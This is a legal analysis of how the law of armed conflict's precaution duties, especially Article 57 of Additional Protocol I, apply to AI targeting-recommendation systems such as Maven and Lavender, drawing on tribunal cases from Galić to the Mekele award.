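# Legal duties of precaution and AI systems that recommend consequential actions

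## What are AI recommendation systems in war, and which rules govern their use?

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, limits how states and armed groups may fight. Some of its rules forbid attacks on civilians outright, and others require attackers to take precautions before they attack. They must find out what the target is, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians nearby, and call off the attack if the harm to those civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the fullest list of these precautions. When it was written, commanders and their staffs worked from maps, photographs and written reports. Armed forces now also use software that proposes targets, predicts civilian casualties and suggests how to attack.

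Software that recommends actions in war is usually called an AI decision-support system. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) describes these systems as tools that help people at different levels of command collect and analyse large data sets, and that may propose a target or a course of action but leave the final decision to a human operator. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes three functions: describing, such as flagging a vehicle in a drone image; predicting, such as forecasting enemy troop movements; and recommending, such as nominating a target or ranking ways to attack it. A single system may perform one or all of these functions.

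Militaries had decision-support software long before the current wave of AI. The older kind follows rules that programmers wrote and always gives the same output for the same input. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from training data, so a system labels an object a missile because it resembles the things labelled "missile" in that data. This makes the output harder to predict and harder for the user to explain. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of this body of law, makes this point in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel.

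An autonomous weapon, unlike a decision-support system, identifies and selects targets and applies force to them with no further human input once someone has activated it. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines in the category. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake does harm only when a person acts on it. The same hardware can fall into either category, depending on its settings and the orders in force. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

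Even when a person is involved, a program that ranks targets can limit how much that person decides, because it determines which targets they look at first and perhaps which ones they never see. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that regulators have treated these systems as benign aids for too long, even though the systems are now used to identify, select and nominate targets and may reduce the human role in decisions that carry legal weight.

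### Four reported systems

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, an American system made by Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used computer vision to sort through drone footage. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Users can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The system also identifies which friendly unit is best placed to strike a given target, and proposes the munition and the line of attack. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on it to pick out priority targets and help choose weapons in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *Beyond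 Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a first army experiment in August 2020 did not go especially well, but that the system had 20,000 active users by 2025 and licences at every US combatant command by early 2026.

Public information about the three Israeli systems is less certain. Much of it traces back to an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine, and Wolf notes that the article's factual basis is disputed. Human Rights Watch (2024) drew on that reporting and on material from Israeli officers, and described the systems as follows.

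Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which a person can become a target. It appears to start with people the military already suspects, identify what they have in common, and search the wider population for others who share it. Where's Daddy? uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a person already marked as a target enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm any other technical details. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) produces lists of structures: tunnels and other military sites, the homes of suspected militants, and so-called power targets, which are civilian buildings attacked for the shock this causes.

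The Israeli military rejects much of this. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies that it is a list of people eligible for attack. The IDF also says that Habsora suggests physical objects for an analyst to look at more closely, and that the analyst then independently examines the basis for each suggestion. The military made a stronger claim in November 2023, when a post on its website presented the Gospel as a means of producing targets rapidly, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The two statements are compatible if "producing" includes the analyst's work. Both sides accept that software suggests candidates and that a person formally designates them, but they disagree about how much that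 person does before doing so.

### One recommendation, from data to strike

Military doctrines divide targeting in different ways. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of these doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result.

Suppose a commander wants to cut off an enemy's supply of missiles. Choosing that aim belongs to the first phase. In 2025, Blanchard and Bruun considered AI use in this phase more an aspiration than a reality, apart from indirect influences such as wargaming. In the second phase, software takes in imagery and intercepted signals and flags a warehouse because the traffic around it resembles that at known depots. An analyst investigates. Under the procedure the IDF describes, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding before the warehouse can go forward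 as a target. The warehouse then joins a list, which software may rank.

Staff must next match a weapon to the building and estimate how many civilians the strike would kill or injure. Software can help with both. According to press accounts collected by Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers used mobile-phone data to see the extent to which residents had left each of 620 areas in Gaza, and drew on this to decide what actions they could take there and with which weapons. The file then goes to an operational commander, who weighs it with operational, humanitarian and legal considerations and decides whether to approve the strike.

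In the third phase, the attacking force finds the target, tracks it and strikes. The Where's Daddy? system would operate in this phase, since it locates a target that someone has already chosen. In the fourth phase, analysts compare the actual damage with the intended damage. Maven can review the damage reports and draw up new target lists within minutes, so one cycle leads directly into the next, and in practice the phases overlap.

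Attacks on people involve a complication that an attack on the warehouse does not. A soldier who meets an armed group in the field only has to determine whether the person in view is a member. Wolf observes that when software picks a name from a database, someone must establish both that the named person belongs to the group and that the person at the place of attack is the one named. Either conclusion can be wrong even if the other is right. Existing targeting procedures typically require only one of these checks for any given target.

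### The rules on targets and on excessive harm

The precautions rest on two prohibitions. The first is distinction, set out in Article 48 of the Protocol, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse can therefore become a military objective when missiles are stored there and stop being one when they are removed, so the age of the data matters legally as well as technically.

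Civilians are protected from attack except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship.

The second prohibition, proportionality, applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, civilian deaths do not by themselves show that an attacker broke the rule. An attacker who expected excessive harm and went ahead still broke it, even if little harm resulted.

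### What Article 57 requires

Article 57 turns these prohibitions into tasks. Its provisions differ in what triggers them and in how much room they leave.

| Provision | Duty | Condition or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects | Applies in all military operations |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Verify that the target is a military objective, has no special protection and is otherwise open to attack under the Protocol | Do "everything feasible" |
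| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose means and methods of attack that avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm | Take "all feasible precautions" |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from launching an attack whose expected incidental harm would be excessive | No feasibility qualification |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack on a target that is not military or has special protection, or where the harm would be excessive | Once this "becomes apparent" |
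| 57(2)(c) | Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians | Unless circumstances do not permit |
| 57(3) | Of several targets offering a similar advantage, choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least | Where a choice is possible |

The duty of constant care applies more widely than the other duties in the table, which concern attacks. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. Constant care covers "military operations", which include movements, manoeuvres and other activities of armed forces with a view to combat, according to *Principle of precautions*, an entry in a legal toolkit from CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn. It is a duty of conduct, and it requires more care when the danger to civilians is greater. Arguably, it already applies when a military builds and maintains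 the database from which targets will later come, well before anyone plans a particular attack.

"Feasible" means, roughly, practicable in the circumstances. It qualifies the duty to verify and the choice of weapons, so what these two require depends on the time, intelligence and equipment available. It does not qualify the duty to refrain. The law may require less checking of a target from a commander under fire than from one planning a strike a week ahead, but neither may launch an attack they expect to cause excessive harm.

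The attacker must also meet all of these duties. If the warehouse does hold missiles, and the expected harm to the neighbours is not excessive, the attacker may still breach the second limb by using a large bomb when an available smaller one would have done the same job with fewer casualties. Meeting every procedural demand does not make a civilian target lawful, because under Article 57(5) no provision of the article may be read as permission to attack civilians.

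Article 58 requires defenders, to the maximum extent feasible, to keep military objectives out of densely populated areas and to move civilians away from such objectives. Under Article 51(8), the attacker must still comply with Article 57 even if the enemy ignores these duties or uses civilians as shields.

### Those who plan or decide

The three duties in Article 57(2)(a) bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", whatever their rank. This plainly covers the commander who approves the strike. The word "plan" extends it to staff who prepare the decision, which in the invented case would probably include the analyst who proposed the warehouse and the officer who matched a weapon to it. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack does not specify whom it binds. It therefore also applies to the people who carry out the attack, such as a pilot who sees a school bus where the file listed a truck.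 The ICRC reads the rules together as binding the persons who "plan, decide on, and carry out" military operations.

Software makes it harder to tell who belongs to this group. People chose the score at which Lavender marks someone as a candidate and which traits in the data would count. Blanchard and Bruun note that such systems can require decisions about types of target as early as the design stage. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a mistaken attack on civilians becomes more likely, including the choice of the method for classifying people and the features it uses. If he is right, whoever makes those choices carries out part of the verification, perhaps years before the attack and without ever seeing a target list. This does not necessarily make an engineer a planner in the treaty's sense. The safer conclusion is that the military using the system must account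 for those choices, since its commanders rely on them.

### States outside the Protocol

The states whose systems have drawn the most attention are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* counts 175 ratifications as of June 2025, and lists the United States and Iran as having signed but not ratified, and Israel as not having signed. President Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that the treaty was "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". Even without ratifying it, these states are bound by customary international law, which arises from general practice that states accept as legally binding.

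Most of the precautions are part of customary law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Precautions in Attack*, a chapter of the ICRC's study of customary law, found that state practice establishes both the duty of constant care and the duty to take all feasible precautions against incidental harm. They trace the idea to a 1907 Hague convention on naval bombardment, which required a commander firing on military targets in an undefended port to take due measures so that the town suffered as little as possible. They found that the rule applies both in wars between states and in conflicts with armed groups, so lawyers can apply it to Gaza without first settling which kind of conflict is under way there. Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably customary too.

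The American position is less clear. Richard (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, compiled official statements in *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* and found that the United States had accepted parts of the Protocol as customary law over the years but had never issued a comprehensive view of the whole.

The United States has long denied that Article 57(3), the last line of the table, is customary law, according to Just Security's *The Updated DoD Law of War Manual*. Under the 2016 edition of the Pentagon's manual, commanders are to choose the target least dangerous to civilians, but only where "all other factors are equal", while the Protocol requires only a "similar" advantage. The manual's example is a railway, which an attacker might disable by hitting track in open country instead of a station in a town. If hitting the track would take more sorties or expose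 more aircrew, the options are no longer equal and the American rule does not apply. Another objection in the Just Security commentary is that a duty to look for alternatives would overload commanders and their staffs. That objection is weaker now that software can list and compare alternatives in seconds.

Richard also quotes the 2016 manual as denying that customary law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt, contrary to Articles 50 and 52. The Pentagon revised the manual in 2023, and the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) notes that the original edition had treated several topics differently, including the rules on doubt. The older denial is therefore no longer a reliable guide to the American view.

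Both the treaty and customary law impose duties on people. The ICRC concludes that humans must make the legal determinations, such as whether a target is lawful or the expected harm excessive. It says they may take a system's output into account, but that relying on one output alone is unlikely to be enough. Software, however, is doing more of the work that leads up to those determinations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Some of the larger staff's work was no doubt clerical, and software may do it better, but a large staff also has more people who might notice that a photograph is old or that two reports disagree. The ICRC warns that when one system combines many steps of analysis into a single output, the user may only be able to approve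 or reject it. Article 57 still requires that user to do everything feasible to verify the target, though much of the evidence comes from the same software that proposed it.

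## What does "feasible" mean, and how have tribunals judged it?

Article 57 requires checks from someone who uses targeting software, but how many depends largely on the word "feasible", which the Protocol does not define. The idea behind the word predates the treaty. In June 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, the British Prime Minister told the House of Commons that attackers must take "reasonable care" to avoid bombing civilians near a military objective. Judges of the ICTY, the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, recalled that statement when they tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić.

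The states that negotiated the Protocol discussed "feasible" at length. In the French text, attackers must do everything "pratiquement possible", or practically possible, to verify a target. In Article 57(4), which covers operations at sea and in the air, the states wrote "all reasonable precautions" instead of using "feasible". *Precautions in Attack Under International Humanitarian Law* (Yashyna, 2018) treats this difference as deliberate.

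When Italy ratified the Protocol in 1986, it declared that "feasible" means "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Canada, Germany and several others made similar declarations, and no party objected. The 1980 treaty rules on landmines and incendiary weapons already used much the same definition. CCDCOE adds that the law does not require any particular method of taking precautions and that the standard changes as militaries gain experience. A check that few armed forces could perform in 1977, such as comparing a building with last week's satellite images, may now take minutes.

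### Does a precaution have to be worth its cost?

The states' definition does not settle whether an attacker must take a precaution that is possible but burdensome. Wolf weighs the civilians whom the precaution would save from death or injury against its military drawbacks: delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops, and targets that escape. He considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs those drawbacks. He points out that the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects, by contrast, applies however much it hampers the attacker.

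Wolf gives the example of a better method of classifying people, which halves the errors but takes more time and computing power. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets. If 200 of them are civilians, the better method removes 100 civilians from the list. If only 10 are civilians, it removes five. The same delay might therefore be obligatory for the less accurate system but optional for the more accurate one.

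The opposing view is that an attacker must take every practicable precaution, without weighing its benefits against its drawbacks. Military considerations then matter only for deciding what is practicable. A drone that is protecting troops elsewhere is not available, and a patrol cannot inspect a building on the far side of a minefield. But if a drone is available and the target is not about to move, the attacker must use the drone.

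The wording of Article 57 gives this view some support. It requires attackers to do "everything feasible" and take "all feasible precautions". Where the drafters wanted a balance, as in the rule on proportionality, they used the word "excessive". When they adopted the article, some delegations said that feasibility included circumstances relevant to the success of military operations. In its 1987 *Commentary on the Additional Protocols*, the ICRC called that criterion too broad, because attackers might invoke military success in general and neglect their humanitarian obligations.

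An attacker can nearly always make one more check, such as watching a building for another day. Without some weighing, it is hard to say when the attacker may stop, and the states' own definition does mention military considerations. Wolf's reading handles this problem better, but it has a weakness when software speeds up the work. If a system proposes ten times as many targets, the attacker gives up more by spending an hour checking one of them, since analysts could have cleared several others in that hour. Under that balance, the attacker would be required to do less checking of each target simply because the machine is fast. Wolf's partial answer is that the duty of precaution also governs the choice of method, so a military would first have to justify choosing the fast one.

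### The reasonable commander

None of the decisions below expressly chooses between these readings. Tribunals have more often asked what a reasonable person would have done in the attacker's position. Most of the decisions come from criminal proceedings, in which a prosecutor must prove intention or at least recklessness. A refusal to prosecute therefore does not establish that the attacker took every feasible precaution.

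In 2000 a committee advised the ICTY prosecutor on whether to investigate NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia. Lawyers often cite its report, although it is advice and not a judgment. The committee proposed that the "reasonable military commander" should decide how much military advantage justifies how much civilian harm. It conceded that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh the two differently, and that commanders from different armed forces would disagree in close cases. It still expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

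The Galić judgment of 2003 contains a fuller version of the test. Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994, while its troops sniped at and shelled the city. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the trial judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They ruled out hindsight, noting that Germany and eight other states had made declarations to that effect. They applied a similar standard to identifying targets, under which an attacker may target a person only if it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant.

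In one incident in the Galić case, shells hit a crowd at a football match. According to the ICTY's case summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), half of the victims were soldiers, but the judges found that, when the attack was planned, it could clearly be expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. A majority convicted Galić of murder, inhumane acts and spreading terror, and sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The appeals chamber increased the sentence to life in 2006.

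When a machine advises a commander, the Galić test depends largely on what counts as "reasonable use" of the available information. A commander may receive a target with a score of 90 out of 100 and also see that the newest photograph of the site is two years old. A court would ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from both facts, so the high score alone would not be a defence. The test is harder to apply if the software searched a database containing the photograph's date but did not show the date to the commander. The judges in Galić did not have to decide whether such information is "available" to the commander.

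### The Belgrade embassy and the duty to seek information

The NATO committee described the duty to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute". A commander must set up an effective intelligence system to collect and evaluate information about possible targets, and must direct forces to use their available technical means to identify targets during operations. Commanders and aircrews keep some discretion over which resources to use. Because targets had been verified with modern technology in the vast majority of cases, the committee accepted that pilots flying above 15,000 feet might be unable to verify a target with the naked eye.

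The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999 was one of the failures. American planners wanted to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, for which they had a street address. None of the three maps they consulted marked the agency or showed the embassy's current location. An intelligence officer then estimated the headquarters' position with land-navigation techniques that give only an approximate location, and mistakenly picked out the embassy. Reviewers compared the coordinates with what an analyst had already entered in the database, a check that the committee called circular. None of the military or intelligence databases they used had the embassy's correct location. Late in the process, another intelligence officer suspected an error, but the warning never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike. The missiles killed three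 Chinese citizens and injured about 15 other people.

According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Thomas Pickering, the US official who presented the American findings in Beijing that June, admitted that the planners had never consulted anyone who might have recognised the building. The United States apologised and agreed to pay $28 million to China for the damage and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers.

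The committee nonetheless advised against a criminal investigation. It thought it wrong to blame the aircrew, who had received the wrong target, or senior leaders, who had received wrong information from another agency. Commanders who rely on software might offer the same defence, that the data came from someone else. The report is a weak precedent for that defence because the committee worked mainly from public documents, interviewed nobody who had directed or flown the campaign, and tended to assume that NATO's public statements were reliable. NATO gave only general answers when the prosecutor's office asked about specific incidents. Amnesty International reached a conflicting conclusion about the campaign. According to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal, the prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, attributed the difference partly to her need for evidence that would prove a crime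 beyond reasonable doubt.

The account of the error itself is more useful. A reviewer who compares a proposed target with the records the software used to propose it repeats the circular check in the Belgrade case, because the target will match those records even if they are wrong. The reviewer needs a source that could contradict the proposal, such as a recent photograph or a person who knows the street.

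A warning can also come too late to act on. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft fired a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge, and a passenger train came into view while the bomb was in flight. The committee estimated that the crew had less than seven or eight seconds to react, so they could do little about the first bomb. By the time they fired a second bomb, they knew that a train was on the bridge. They aimed at the other end of the bridge, but the bomb also hit the train. At least ten people died. The committee's members disagreed over whether firing the second bomb was reckless, but they all advised against an investigation.

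### Repeated strikes and a 200-metre rule

The committee reasoned that if NATO's precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures did not necessarily make them inadequate. NATO aircraft had flown 10,484 strike sorties, and the campaign had killed about 500 civilians. A military could similarly defend targeting software by pointing to the software's overall record, but it would first have to measure that record. Even a small error rate produces many wrong targets if the list of targets is long enough.

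In the Kupreškić case, decided in January 2000, ICTY judges remarked that a series of attacks, each in the grey area between lawful and unlawful, might together break the law if the pattern put civilians in too much danger. The case concerned the massacre of more than a hundred Muslim villagers in Ahmići, in central Bosnia, by Bosnian Croat forces in April 1993. The NATO committee found the practical meaning of the judges' remark unclear. It replied that lawful attacks do not add up to a crime merely because there are many of them, and took the judges to mean that one should compare all the civilian victims with the goals of the whole campaign.

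The remark carries limited authority because the judges did not need it to decide the case, which concerned a massacre. But it describes a risk that software increases. A system using one cut-off score can generate hundreds of borderline proposals, and each may go to a different officer who never sees the others. Someone has to assess the proposals as a whole, but present procedures may not assign that task to anyone.

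The Gotovina case turned on a number. In August 1995 Croatian artillery shelled Knin and three other towns in the Krajina, a part of Croatia then under Serb control. The trial judges treated every shell that landed more than 200 metres from a lawful target as evidence of an unlawful attack, and in 2011 they convicted the Croatian generals Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač. The judgment on appeal by the ICTY (2012) sets out the evidence on accuracy, which pointed in several directions:

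- A Dutch artillery expert said that wind, air temperature and other outside factors could each shift a similar shell by 18 to 60 metres at a range of 14.5 kilometres. The guns aimed at Knin were 25 to 27 kilometres away.
- A Croatian artillery chief put the error at 70 to 75 metres in distance at 26 kilometres.
- An officer who had served with the UN in Knin considered a first shot within 400 metres acceptable. Gotovina's lawyers argued that on this figure only 13 of the impacts would count against him.

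The trial judges applied the same 200-metre standard to all four towns, although the guns stood at different distances from them. For Obrovac, they had made no finding about the type of artillery or its distance from the town.

On appeal, all five judges rejected the 200-metre standard, according to the summary the ICTY read out in court. They found that the trial judges had not explained the figure and that it "was not linked to any evidence", as quoted in the International Crimes Database's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač*. Three of the five then held that the remaining evidence could not prove unlawful shelling, and acquitted both men. Judge Agius dissented, accusing the majority of an "overly compartmentalised and narrow view" of the evidence, IWPR reported. The Cambridge International Law Journal's *The ICTY Appeals Judgement in Prosecutor v Gotovina and Markač* also criticises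 the majority for not replacing the rejected standard with one of its own.

Gotovina concerned indiscriminate shelling rather than the precautions in Article 57, and the appeal judges were criticising the trial judges' reasoning. But their objection also applies to the numbers in targeting software. Officers who accept every name with a score above 80 should be able to explain why the threshold is 80. If developers measured the error rate in one city, applying it to another also requires evidence, much as a margin of error for guns at 14 kilometres is weak evidence of their margin at 27.

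### The bombs on the Ayder School

The closest precedent for machine-assisted attacks comes from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. After the war, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission in The Hague heard each state's claims against the other. Its *Partial Award* on the central front, issued in April 2004, decided who was liable for an air raid on Mekele, a city in northern Ethiopia.

On 5 June 1998, Eritrea sent four single-pilot aircraft to Mekele, one after another. The airport housed military aircraft and was unquestionably a lawful target. The first aircraft strafed it, and the second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway. At about 5 p.m., the third dropped its cluster bombs on the Ayder School and the surrounding neighbourhood, about seven kilometres from the airport. Ethiopia said the fourth aircraft bombed the same neighbourhood an hour later, but Eritrea denied this. By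 Ethiopia's count, the bombs killed 53 civilians, including 12 schoolchildren, and wounded 185.

The aircraft reportedly had computerised aiming systems. The pilot lined up the target on a cockpit display and pressed a switch, and the computer released the bombs at the right moment to hit it. Eritrea maintained that the third aircraft's computer was set for anti-aircraft defences at least four kilometres from Ayder and the fourth's for the airport, and that both pilots had reported hitting their targets. Ethiopia replied that two aircraft were extremely unlikely to hit the same wrong place by accident, and that Eritrea must have aimed at the school.

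The commission found that both aircraft had bombed Ayder. It relied on video, hospital records, a Reuters report from that day and several witnesses, one of whom had seen the first bombing and been injured in the second. It did not believe that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians. Eritrea had few aircraft and urgent reasons to use them against the airport, and it had nothing to gain from starting an exchange of attacks on towns with a stronger air force. The commission listed several other explanations but could not determine which was correct. In the confusion of the day, crews might have loaded the same inaccurate data into both computers. The third pilot might have released too early, through computer error, human error or an attempt to avoid anti-aircraft fire. The fourth might have aimed at the smoke from the earlier bombs.

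The commission nevertheless held Eritrea liable. It took its standard from Article 57, whose customary status neither state had disputed. It accepted Eritrea's choice of the airport and of weapons, and even its use of inexperienced pilots and ground crew, since Eritrea had hardly any experienced ones and the law does not require "precautions that are practically impossible". But it objected to how Eritrea carried out the raid. Two of the three bombing runs came nowhere near their intended targets, which the commission took as a clear sign of "a lack of essential care".

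Eritrea's conduct after the raid weakened its case. The deputy commander of its air force had questioned the third pilot, who was on a first mission, but not the fourth, and had not ordered an inspection of either pilot's aircraft or its computer. The commission saw no evidence that Eritrea had changed its training or doctrine. Eritrea also refused to identify the pilots or supply evidence from them. Because only Eritrea held the information that could explain the error, the commission drew adverse inferences from its silence. The commission left compensation for a later stage and delivered its final awards in August 2009, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*. Those awards put a monetary value on the damage at Mekele, as MyJoyOnline reported.

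Ethiopia did not have to prove whether a programmer, a computer or a pilot had caused the error. Victims of a strike recommended by software would find the cause even harder to prove, because the error could lie in the training data, the model, the cut-off score, the display or the officer's judgment, and the attacker would hold nearly all the records. Under the commission's approach, a state that keeps no logs or refuses to produce them risks a finding against it. In Gotovina, the lack of sound evidence on accuracy helped the accused because the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In the Mekele case, the claim was against a state, the standard of proof was clear and convincing evidence, and the state's failure to produce its records counted against it.

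The award has limits as a precedent. The commission inferred carelessness from the result and never specified what Eritrea should have done differently. It noted that the approach to the airport crossed densely populated districts, but did not base its finding on the route. Carelessness is easy to infer when two runs out of three fail, but would be much harder to infer from one wrong strike in a thousand, where the NATO committee's point about overall success rates would apply. The aiming computers also only carried out people's decisions and did not propose the airport or any other target.

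### Targeted killings and the Kunduz tankers

National courts have looked more closely at what an attacker must know about the people under attack. In December 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled on a petition from a human rights organisation, the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, against the policy of killing suspected militants in the occupied territories. The court neither banned the policy nor approved it in general, but set conditions for each attack. The army must have thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities, and it carries a heavy burden of proof. It may not kill someone it could stop by less harmful means, such as arrest. Harm to bystanders must be proportionate, and a thorough, independent investigation must follow.

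These conditions are directly relevant to software that scores people. A person's resemblance to known militants may be a reason to investigate, but it is not verified information about what that person has done. The duty to investigate afterwards is also consistent with the Mekele award, in which the commission criticised Eritrea for failing to examine its aircraft.

German courts were more lenient towards a commander who had relied on a poor source. On 4 September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that Taliban fighters had seized near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. The tankers were stuck on a sandbank, and people from nearby villages had come to collect fuel. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. Klein had infrared video of people around the tankers, but it did not show who they were. He also had an Afghan informant, who repeatedly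 assured German staff by telephone that only insurgents were there.

Federal prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because they accepted that Klein had believed no civilians were present. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed a compensation claim by victims' relatives. It held that German state liability law does not cover military operations abroad, and that Klein had in any case breached no duty, since he had used the sources of information available to him. The father of two boys who died took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), that court found the German investigation adequate but did not rule on whether the strike was lawful.

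The German reasoning is open to criticism. The informant's repeated answers all came from one source, and the video could not confirm the most important part of the story. Similarly, officers who run the same query again, or consult a second model trained on the same data, may feel more certain without having learned anything new.

### Where the decisions stop

In these decisions, courts consistently judge attackers by the information reasonably available to them at the time and require them to make an effort to obtain it. A commander does not have to foresee what only later inquiries could reveal, but cannot plead ignorance of something that a reasonable search would have found.

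No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an attacker who followed an AI recommendation took all feasible precautions. When one does, it will have to decide what information counts as "available" if a system holds far more data than its users can read. The court could count only what the commander saw, or it could include whatever a simple query would have retrieved. The duty to run an effective intelligence system supports the broader reading, at least for state responsibility, because a system that stores a warning without showing it to anyone is not effective. It is harder to hold an individual officer criminally responsible for a record that never appeared on the screen.

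The dispute over the burden of precautions also remains open. The Mekele commission excused only precautions that were "practically impossible", which fits the view that attackers must do whatever is practicable. The NATO committee left commanders some discretion over how to use their resources, which is closer to Wolf's balance. The choice between these readings may decide whether a military that could check every proposed target must do so, even if it would then strike fewer of them.

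## What must be checked before a proposed target counts as verified?

A civilian can end up on a target list because someone misread the law, chose a poor way of telling fighters from civilians, relied on a misleading sign, missed a software fault or confused one person with another. Wolf assigns each mistake to a separate stage and thinks the duty to verify covers all of the stages. If it covered only the first, an attacker could carefully establish that a factory was a military objective, send aircraft too high for the pilots to tell it from nearby civilian factories, and still claim to have verified the target.

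Wolf's main example is Lavender, as press reports describe it. Most of the detail comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine investigation that relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

### From a legal category to a person at an address

Before anyone looks for targets, lawyers and commanders decide who or what may lawfully be attacked. They can decide case by case ("this bridge") or for a whole class ("active members of armed group X"). If they define the class too broadly, civilians can be killed even when every later step is carried out correctly.

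Specialists disagree about which members of an organised armed group may be attacked. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, hold that any member may be, apart from medical and religious personnel. The ICRC would limit this to members with a "continuous combat function", so a group's bookkeeper would count as a civilian. The precaution here is to define precisely in law who may be attacked, and Wolf sees few signs that states plan to leave that task to software.

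Training data can still change the definition without a lawyer's involvement. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Its training examples, he said, included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on those examples will flag people who resemble civil defence workers, even if the legal definition excludes them. Someone therefore has to compare the labels in the data with that definition.

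The military then chooses a method for sorting people into targets and non-targets. Soldiers can judge the people they meet, analysts can go through files by hand, or software can propose names for analysts to confirm. The military errs if it picks a method that marks more civilians as targets than an available alternative would. To avoid this, it has to test the methods before use and compare their error rates. Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to do worse than people.

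The next things to check are the features the method uses to recognise a target, and then the classification itself, in which software applies those features and a person accepts or rejects the result. A software or hardware fault can mark someone who lacks the chosen features. The reviewer can also miss an error, and automation bias makes that more likely. Technical fixes address software and hardware faults. For reviewers' mistakes, Wolf suggests careful selection and training, reasonable working hours and enough time for each case.

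Finally, the attacker has to find the chosen person and confirm their identity. In Gaza this reportedly depended on mobile phones. Human Rights Watch considers a phone an unreliable stand-in for its owner, since people in a war zone change numbers and devices. It also considers neither phone-mast triangulation nor GPS data accurate enough on its own for a precision strike. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that a man marked as a target would often give his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, who was then bombed at home with his family. B. said such cases made up most of Lavender's mistakes. In Wolf's scheme they are errors of identification, and no improvement to Lavender's scoring would prevent them. A second, independent sign of identity, such as a recent image of the person entering the house, might prevent them.

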